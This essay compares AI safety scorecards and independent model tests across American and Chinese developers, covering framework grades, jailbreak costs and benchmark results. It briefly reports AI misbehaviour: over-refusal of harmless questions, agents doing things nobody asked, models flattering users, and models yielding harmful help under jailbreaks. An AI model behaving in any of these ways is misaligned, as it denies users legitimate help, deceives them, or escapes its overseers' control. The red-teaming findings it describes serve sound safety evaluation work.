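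The contrast between American self-regulation and Chinese law is less simple now that California, New York and Illinois have new laws, which the July 2026 grading sheets also summarized. These laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and reviewers reward such documents. Chinese law instead requires companies to report to a regulator. This difference offers a more specific explanation for the geographic pattern in grades than national attitudes to safety do, but xAI's grades fell in the same edition, so American law evidently did not raise every American company's grades.

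### Pledges in Seoul and in China

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The table shows each company's position on both sets of commitments and on the EU code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. All the information in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading sheets.

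| Company | Seoul commitments | Own safety framework | Chinese commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | – | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | – | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | – | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Published | – | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Published | – | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Signed | None | – | Signed |
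| Z.ai | Signed | None | Signed | No public position |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | Signed | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | Signed | No public position |

Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai is the hardest to excuse on cultural grounds, because it made the Seoul promise, which DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never did, and had not kept it two years later. The French company Mistral also made the promise and did not keep it, so the failure is not unique to China.

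The Chinese commitments only partly overlap with Western frameworks. One is for companies to evaluate the safety and reliability of their models, especially in fields such as healthcare, finance, education and law. Another covers regular tests of whether attackers could break into their systems. A third is for companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which is closer to what Western frameworks cover but much vaguer.

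In July 2026, reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing commitments like these, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". DeepSeek signed but still received an F for safety frameworks.

### Did briefing the reviewers raise Chinese scores?

The July 2025 grading sheets contained only a short note on the Chinese filing system, under the indicator for dangerous-capability tests. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute added a briefing that gave reviewers an overview of Chinese law, from binding statutes to political speeches, and summarized the relevant rules in each domain. The institute wanted reviewers to stop judging Chinese companies by assumptions drawn from Britain and the United States.

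Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose from an F to a D in that edition. Their domain scores show where the points came from.

| Domain | Z.ai, July 2025 | Z.ai, December 2025 | DeepSeek, July 2025 | DeepSeek, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
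| Governance and accountability | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Information sharing | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0 | 1.74 |

If the briefing raised scores, the gains should be largest in the domains where Chinese law is most relevant. These are current harms, which includes labelling and privacy, and information sharing, which includes incident reporting. DeepSeek's results fit this well. The two domains account for about two-thirds of its overall rise, and reviewers praised the labelling and reporting rules. The institute had also added three indicators to information sharing, but these are unlikely to have helped DeepSeek because all three were pledges it had not signed.

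Z.ai fits this pattern less well because its score for current harms did not change and its largest gain was in risk assessment, where the briefing told reviewers that no binding national rule applied. In that area, reviewers credited Z.ai for its own choices about outside testing.

DeepSeek's score for safety frameworks is the clearest sign of a change in grading. It rose from 0 to 0.55 even though the company had no framework in either edition. The briefing may have made reviewers more generous, but the change may also have come from two new panel members, Yi Zeng, from Beijing, and Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. We can't separate these causes using the published scores. The briefing probably accounts for a good part of DeepSeek's rise and less of Z.ai's.

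Any help it gave had ended by July 2026, despite an updated briefing. DeepSeek's grade for information sharing fell from a C- to a D-, although the reporting rules that had impressed reviewers in December were still in force.

### The argument over Western norms

The case for the Chinese companies is that reviewers judge them by Western standards. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged this in July 2025, when it called its own method "rather Western-centric". Its main concern was that the method rewards self-governance and information sharing, which it described as far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that language barriers might have affected its assessment of Chinese documents, and that several indicators had limited relevance to Chinese companies. One example is the report to the G7, since China is not a member.

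The Future of Life Institute told reviewers it was not obvious whether companies were more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. Events since then have favoured the Chinese approach. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, whereas a Chinese company can't revise its legal duties in this way. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere, yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from a C+ to a B-.

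The reply is that those legal duties mostly concern other harms. A chatbot can pass an assessment for unlawful content, label everything it produces and protect its users' data without anyone having checked whether it could help someone make a pathogen. A company can therefore follow the law without addressing the reviewers' questions about catastrophic risk. The July 2026 reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

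This reply is strong for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, where Chinese law offers little substitute for a company's own work. It is weaker for information sharing and governance, because a company might report incidents to its regulator or have decent internal complaint channels without outsiders knowing.

Suppose that in December 2025 reviewers had given every Chinese company Google DeepMind's scores for safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains closest to the norms in dispute. Recalculating from the Future of Life Institute's figures gives Z.ai an overall score of 1.44, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud 1.42 each. All three would have finished above xAI (1.17) and Meta (1.10), but more than 0.6 points below Google DeepMind (2.08).

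The adjustment is generous because it gives the Chinese companies credit for frameworks they never wrote, but it may also be too small, because risk assessment depends on what companies publish too. Still, it suggests that Western norms could easily account for whether the Chinese companies rank above or below Meta and xAI, but explain much less of the gap between the Chinese companies and the top three. Those norms can't explain away the ratings of Meta and xAI, because both are American companies and reviewers judged them by their own country's standards.

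## Do other scorecards give the same ordering?

Two other scorecards, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, also put xAI well behind Anthropic, but they order Google DeepMind and Meta differently. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. SaferAI rates no Chinese companies, and AI Lab Watch rates only DeepSeek, which scores near zero in most categories, as do Meta and xAI. The AI Safety Index uses material from both scorecards, so neither is a fully independent check on it.

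### SaferAI's ratings since 2024

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings in October 2024. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5. SaferAI called Meta's and Mistral's risk management "very weak" and gave xAI 0. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024) that the ratings would serve as a stopgap until governments made their own assessments.

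By July 2025 SaferAI was scoring companies in percentages, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Google DeepMind had dropped from second in the first ratings to fourth, behind Meta.

A change of method probably explains part of Google DeepMind's fall. In 2024 SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports released with new models. In 2025 it scored only the frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), SaferAI's full account of the method, gives three reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped.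 Companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. The reports released with new models vary so much in depth, even within one company, that they are hard to score consistently. But the change removed credit for research and testing, two areas in which Google DeepMind does much better than Meta on the AI Safety Index. It also helped xAI, which could now score well above zero with just the draft framework it had published in February 2025.

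Stelling and colleagues extended the ratings to all 12 companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Country of owner | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | US | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
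| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | US | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | US | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | US | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | US | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | US | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | US | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | US | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
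| Cohere | Canada | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had replaced the frameworks behind these scores. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 version and xAI its August 2025 version, so the table is a better guide to the current policies of OpenAI and xAI than to those of the other three companies.

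### How a framework earns points

SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into the four parts in the table, and each part makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within each part, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

A company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% means nobody could expect more. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the parts, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that the first two had treated all the companies alike.

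One criterion is whether a company has set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every type of danger it covers. The tolerance can be a number, such as a limit on deaths or economic damage, or a description of an outcome the company won't allow.

Meta got 75%, the highest score on this criterion, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. These include widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.

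xAI got 50%. It gives a number for misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind got only 10%, because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

The criterion measures whether a company has set a limit, not whether the limit is sensible. So Meta could score well on it even though the AI Safety Index's reviewers thought its trigger for protective measures was too high. None of the companies says how likely a catastrophe would have to be to be unacceptable, although the industries SaferAI borrows from include that probability in a risk tolerance.

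These standards are demanding, and Stelling and colleagues describe them as an aspiration. They calculate that a company that copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion would still get only 54%. Anthropic's 34% looks less bad next to that figure, but the gap also means that Anthropic could improve a lot by copying what other companies already promise.

### Why Meta passed Google DeepMind

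Meta's best result was 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, one percentage point behind OpenAI and ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both got 21%. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, sorts models into tiers of danger, and says how tightly it will restrict access at each tier. At the highest tier, only a small number of experts may use the model. Meta also clearly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail.

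That last promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could carry on if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. Meta scored 50% for the promise, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and no company scored higher.

Stelling and colleagues give two more reasons for Meta's lead over Google DeepMind. Meta explains in more detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and it makes firmer promises to look for new dangers after release. Google DeepMind lost points for using more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

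Google DeepMind had also made its framework vaguer during 2025. An earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The newer version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named internal councils responsible for safety with an "appropriate governance function", and lets Google DeepMind justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already created. Google DeepMind lost points on several criteria because of these changes, but its overall score stayed at 20%, so it presumably gained points elsewhere.

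Meta scored only 15% on governance. It got 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, but much less for having people who could challenge that decision. It got 0% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, 0% for internal audits, and 10% for outside audits. It got 25% for an internal risk committee because it mentions a leadership group but doesn't give it a clear role.

Google DeepMind scored even lower on governance, with 12%, and xAI scored 16%. Anthropic's 49% was the highest score for any company in any of the four parts. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, a process for staff to report violations anonymously, and a trust outside the board that it consults about changes to its policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

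Anthropic's lead over Meta and xAI comes almost entirely from two of the four parts, risk treatment and governance. It beat Meta by 21 points and xAI by 36 in risk treatment, and beat both by more than 30 in governance. In identifying risks, it was three points ahead of Meta and four ahead of xAI. In analysing them, it tied with xAI and was six points behind Meta. All three companies could describe the dangers, but Anthropic said much more about what it would do about them and who would be responsible.

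Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means little, since a different judgment on a few criteria could reverse it. The 13-point gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is harder to dismiss, especially as Google DeepMind scored only four points above xAI. SaferAI's ratings therefore separate Anthropic and OpenAI from the other three, whereas the AI Safety Index groups Google DeepMind with Anthropic and OpenAI.

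The index differs less from other scorecards when it covers the same subject. In July 2025, it gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI identical scores in its safety frameworks domain. Google DeepMind ranks in the index's top three largely because of what it has published about its tests and research, rather than because of strong written commitments.

### xAI's written promises

xAI did better at describing dangers than at saying how it would prevent them. It lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold help. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that had published such a breakdown in its framework, and xAI's score for risk identification equalled Google DeepMind's.

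xAI got 5% for risk treatment, the lowest score of the 12. It got 0% for protecting its models from theft because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". It got 10% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model. The AI Safety Index's reviewers made a similar complaint in July 2026.

xAI's overall score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in the paper, after xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version in August. The draft had promised outside testing of its safeguards, but the final version says only that xAI may share certain information with outside testers. The draft said that xAI would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and the final version says that it "may" do so. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking skill exceeded those in the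 draft.

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI takes such promises at face value, and it gave xAI 75% for committing to tell the public about risks. It can also underrate a company that has good internal practices but describes them badly. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should document these practices publicly anyway. That is reasonable if the aim is accountability, but it doesn't make the scores a better measure of each company's safety.

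California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The law may bring promises and practice closer together, but it could also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

### The missing Chinese companies

SaferAI scores only published frameworks, so it has no score for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Its ratings therefore can't show that Meta or xAI is level with the Chinese companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies without grading them, and it includes no Chinese company either.

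Giving the Chinese companies 0% would put them 16 points below xAI and 21 below Meta, but it would treat a missing document as evidence about everything the document might have covered. The AI Safety Index's briefings explain that Chinese law directs companies to report to regulators instead.

The list of companies that never published a framework is more informative. Stelling and colleagues name 18 companies that promised one under the Seoul commitments. Twelve published one and six did not: Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax. So none of the three Chinese companies published a framework, compared with 12 of the other 15.

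This supports the geography explanation, at least for who writes frameworks, although the evidence comes from only three companies. But country does not always determine whether a developer publishes one. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

### Companies outside the usual comparison

Seven of the companies in SaferAI's table are not in the AI Safety Index. They are useful because they add more American companies and three from countries the index leaves out.

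G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It was the only company with a proper management committee for AI risk, and it committed to annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework and to sharing detailed information with its government. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The high score could reflect good advice from SaferAI, or simply the advantage of being rated by an organization that helped write the framework. Either way, it is weak evidence about the effect of being based in the United Arab Emirates.

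Microsoft and Amazon both got 18%, the median score. Amazon got the highest score, 74%, for describing how it protects models from theft. It named its encryption standards and used mathematical methods to verify some of its protections, which fits its long experience of selling cloud computing. Microsoft got 90% for explaining how its framework fits into how the rest of the company works, but only 7% for risk identification, tied with Naver and Cohere for the lowest score. Both companies seem to have applied their existing strengths in security and administration to AI without saying much about which new dangers they expect.

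Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10%. SaferAI gave it 90% for letting its board or a risk committee make the final decision on a model, and 90% for promising to repeat its tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But it got 0% for its measures against theft and little for most other criteria.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, came last with 8%. It clearly explains how it ranks the risks it accepts as real, but it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that act or replicate on their own, because it considers research on these dangers too immature to show that they are likely. SaferAI's criteria make little allowance for a company that considers the evidence for catastrophic risk weak and plans accordingly.

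The nine American-owned companies average 21%, and the other three average 14%. Much of this gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the American average is 17%, and the remaining seven companies range from 11% for Magic, a startup that builds coding models, to 21% for Meta. The foreign average also drops without G42, to 9%, but that leaves only two companies. Both are much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon, so their low scores may have as much to do with resources as with country.

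Leading AI developers don't necessarily have good frameworks either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are too weak to trigger them.

### AI Lab Watch

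Zach Stein-Perlman launched the first version of AI Lab Watch without funding or an organization behind it. He lists actions that companies could take, collects public information about what they do, and combines the results using his own weights. Unlike SaferAI, he gives credit for research and other work outside a framework. The 2025 version rates seven companies, including Microsoft and DeepSeek (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

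These are the scores in five of his categories. Those for risk information and planning date from July 2025, and the others come from the final version of the site.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
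| Protecting models from the most capable attackers | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A simple average of the five rows gives Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, xAI 6%, Meta 5%, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 2%. Stein-Perlman weighted his categories differently, but the simple average is close to the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues report for Google DeepMind (20%) and Meta (5%).

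This is the same grouping as in the AI Safety Index, with Meta and xAI much closer to DeepSeek than to any of the top three. Microsoft is also in the lower group, one point above DeepSeek, although it got the median score from SaferAI. This suggests that Microsoft had written a respectable policy but had not done much of the further work that Stein-Perlman was looking for.

The many zeros may make the companies look more alike than they are. Two of the categories concern preparations for AI systems much more capable than those of 2025, and hardly any company had made such preparations. OpenAI also got 0% in both. Meta and DeepSeek both fell short of a very high standard in these categories, but they may have fallen short by different amounts.

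In the categories where scores varied more, Meta and xAI each had one partial strength that the other lacked. Meta's 25% for safety research was closer to OpenAI's 35% than to DeepSeek's 8%. xAI's 28% for sharing information about risks was more than double Google DeepMind's score and just below OpenAI's. The AI Safety Index showed the same contrast between xAI and Meta on information sharing in December 2025.

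In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the 2025 version, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He had few other assessments to compare the numbers with. In his newsletter post *I made a new safety scorecard*, he said his companion site on dangerous-capability tests was more or less the only analysis of those tests he knew of.

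The scores are also old, because Stein-Perlman announced in September 2025 that he was no longer maintaining the site. They predate DeepSeek's brief improvement in the AI Safety Index in December 2025, Meta's new framework of April 2026 and the sharp fall in xAI's index score in July 2026.

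## Do tests of the models and the record of incidents show the same grouping?

Tests of the models show only part of the grouping. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are usually the hardest to misuse, which fits their grades in the AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind's models often do much worse and sometimes score about the same as Meta's. Chinese models tend to come last, but xAI's have scored below them on some tests. Incident counts don't show the grouping, largely because companies differ so much in what they detect and disclose.

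### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a China-based safety organization led by Brian Tse, tests models itself for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, so the platform depends much less than the index does on what developers publish. Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarizes the first report, which in late 2025 covered 15 developers and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By July 2026 the platform covered 47 models and a fifth area, manipulation.

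In each area, a model gets two composite scores. The capability score comes from benchmarks of dangerous skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting biology experiments. The safety score comes from benchmarks that measure how often a model refuses harmful questions, how well it resists 31 kinds of jailbreak (ways around its safeguards), and how honest it is. Honesty is included because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Concordia also calculates a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

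In the first report, the Claude and GPT families had consistently low risk in all four areas. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models became riskier and then improved on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The risk of losing control of xAI's Grok rose sharply, as did the biological risk from the Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent. The summary describes no trend for Meta. On the jailbreak benchmark, only Claude and GPT consistently scored above 80 out of 100, and a fifth of all models scored below 60.

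These results don't divide neatly by country. Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models had similar safety scores overall, with open-weight models notably worse only on biology. By the summer of 2026, the results divided more by country. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described a chart from the platform on which proprietary models, mostly American, were on or above a "45-degree line", and open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tended to be below it.

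The line comes from a 2024 speech by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, who argued that safety should rise in step with capability. A model below the line has safeguards that lag behind its capabilities. But the line's position depends on how Concordia scales two composite scores, and Labenz says he has not traced what the scores mean for a model's behaviour. A weak model with weak safeguards could sit on the line, so being on it doesn't mean a model is hard to misuse.

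In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (unrelated to the LessWrong post of the same name) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

### FAR.AI's price of misuse

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four proprietary models by running the same attacks against each for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

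| Model | Company | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that worked in every area; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

This ordering matches the AI Safety Index, but the gaps between companies differ. Google DeepMind scored 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.36 above xAI in the July 2026 index, while on FAR.AI's test its model was far closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. Much of Google DeepMind's credit in the index is for testing and research, which don't guarantee strong safeguards on a model the public can use.

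Both weaker models resisted biological misuse notably better than chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained that developers had started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. Google DeepMind and xAI therefore seem able to build better safeguards but had not extended them to other areas.

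The dollar figures are estimates for a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. Gleave says a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards within weeks.

FAR.AI tested no Meta or Chinese model for the leaderboard. It left open-weight models, most of them Chinese, off the leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Labenz took this to mean that Chinese models are easier to misuse than Gemini or Grok. That may be true, but a few hours of a researcher's time is hard to compare with $58 of computing. The comparison also mixes the effect of nationality with that of open weights, which make safeguards easier to remove.

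### The benchmark scores behind the index

The AI Safety Index also uses raw test results, including those from HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks run by Stanford. HELM Safety was still an indicator in the July 2026 edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores for the December 2025 edition, which have a maximum of 1.

| Model | Company | Average of five benchmarks | HarmBench alone | Average of the other four |
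|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the variation comes from HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses requests for harmful help. Every model scored about 0.95 or more on the other four benchmarks, which include tests for social bias and needless refusals, so the averages alone could easily make the companies look much alike.

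On HarmBench, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic score far above the other four. Google DeepMind's and Meta's are level in the middle, and DeepSeek's and xAI's are at the bottom. This groups xAI with a Chinese company but not with Meta. The scores cover only one Chinese model because Stanford had not evaluated the latest ones from Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Meta's middling result may overstate how well its model resists determined users. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), by Tong, Zhao and colleagues including the AI Safety Index reviewer Yi Zeng, covers a wider set of tests. According to a blog summary of the results, Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick almost never gave harmful help when asked directly, but did so about 30% of the time under jailbreak attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also exceeded 30%, while Claude's rate stayed negligible.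 Claude did badly on other tests, often failing when it acted autonomously and flattering users almost every time.

### Open weights and new versions

Some of what looks like a national difference comes from how companies release their models. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It found "profound susceptibility" to manipulation across the group, with attacks succeeding two to ten times as often over a long conversation as in a single message. The group included OpenAI, even though its proprietary models do very well on other tests.

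More recent results also show open-weight models doing badly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when acting as autonomous agents. The tracker it covers appears to be Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on new models. Gray Swan's tracker puts the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

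British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model was much less skilled at hacking than the leading American models, which limits the damage its weak safeguards could allow.

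Tests of the model alone can make a Chinese company's service look less safe than it is. Labenz saw several Chinese apps begin to answer a sensitive question and then replace the answer with a refusal, presumably because a separate system was monitoring the model. Tests of downloaded weights don't include these protections, but Concordia tests a company's own online service wherever it can, which includes at least some of them.

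Chinese regulators likewise focus on services. People Labenz met in China told him that the newest models are too large to run on a laptop, so most users will reach them through a business that can add its own controls. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Their argument is reasonable for casual misuse, but a well-funded attacker could still run the model without those controls. Labenz thinks the Chinese government, unlike any other, could suppress a dangerous model inside its country after release.

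A developer's ranking can change completely with a new version of its model. In July 2026 F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 46.58 and Grok 4.3 16.25. This contradicts the claim that Chinese models are always easier to misuse than Grok. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third among all models with 93.31. Each score describes one version of a model, so it would be a mistake to treat any of them as a lasting fact about xAI.

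Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate uses. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and passed him to a less capable model. OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate a cyberattack because the proprietary ones refused to help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives models credit for answering harmless questions as well as for refusing harmful ones.

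### Labenz's argument about the American average

In August 2026, after two weeks in China, Labenz accepted that Chinese models have weaker safeguards on average, but argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's apparent lead in safety. He thought the other American companies had a slim advantage over Chinese developers, and placed Google slightly ahead of the rest.

Removing the two companies and recalculating the averages gives these results. Google DeepMind counts as American here because of its owner.

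| Measure | American average | Without OpenAI and Anthropic | Chinese average | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 1.87 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| HELM Safety average | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 (DeepSeek only) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| HarmBench | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.47 (DeepSeek only) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

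So Labenz is broadly right, especially about the models themselves. Removing OpenAI and Anthropic closes about 60% of the gap on HarmBench and 40% to 50% of the gap in the index. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the remaining gap in the index, which would be only 0.25 points in July 2026 without it.

Removing the two best performers from one side will always make that side look worse, which is an obvious objection to Labenz's comparison. He could reply that he wanted to show that the American average reflects two unusual companies more than other American developers, and wasn't trying to compare the countries fairly. He acknowledged that the American lead is larger if the average gives more weight to the most widely used products.

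Labenz's case is weaker if Chinese models really are easier to misuse than Gemini and Grok, because a national difference would then remain even without OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported this ordering himself, from both Gleave and Concordia. The benchmark scores are less consistent. On HarmBench, Gemini is well ahead of DeepSeek, but Grok is slightly behind it. Google DeepMind's models are therefore probably harder to misuse than Chinese models, but it is uncertain whether xAI's are.

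Anthropic, one of the two companies Labenz praised, sponsors his programme, and an advertisement for Claude interrupted this episode. He paid for his own flights and hotels. The calculations above don't depend on his judgment, though the Chinese benchmark figure depends on a single model.

He also found that established Chinese companies such as Alibaba, perhaps because they had more to lose, seemed more inclined to do safety work than startups racing to catch up. Concordia had reviewed ten major Chinese developers and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a new model, though not with every release.

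Labenz compared the startups' attitude to Meta's when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. As he understood it, Meta reasoned that its models were about a year behind the best ones, so any disaster they made possible would probably have happened already. A company in any country could reason this way, but the argument becomes less reassuring as the company's models get closer to the best ones.

### Good grades and bad incidents

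The companies at the top of the index don't have the fewest recorded incidents. OpenAI, which came second, had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. xAI had the scandal over the sexual images that people made with Grok.

Comparing xAI's one scandal with OpenAI's 19 cases by count would wrongly make xAI look safer. The Grok scandal counts as one but covers images made on a mass scale, many of which could have harmed a real person, while OpenAI listed its cases individually. The failures also differed in kind, since Grok complied with requests it should have refused, while OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

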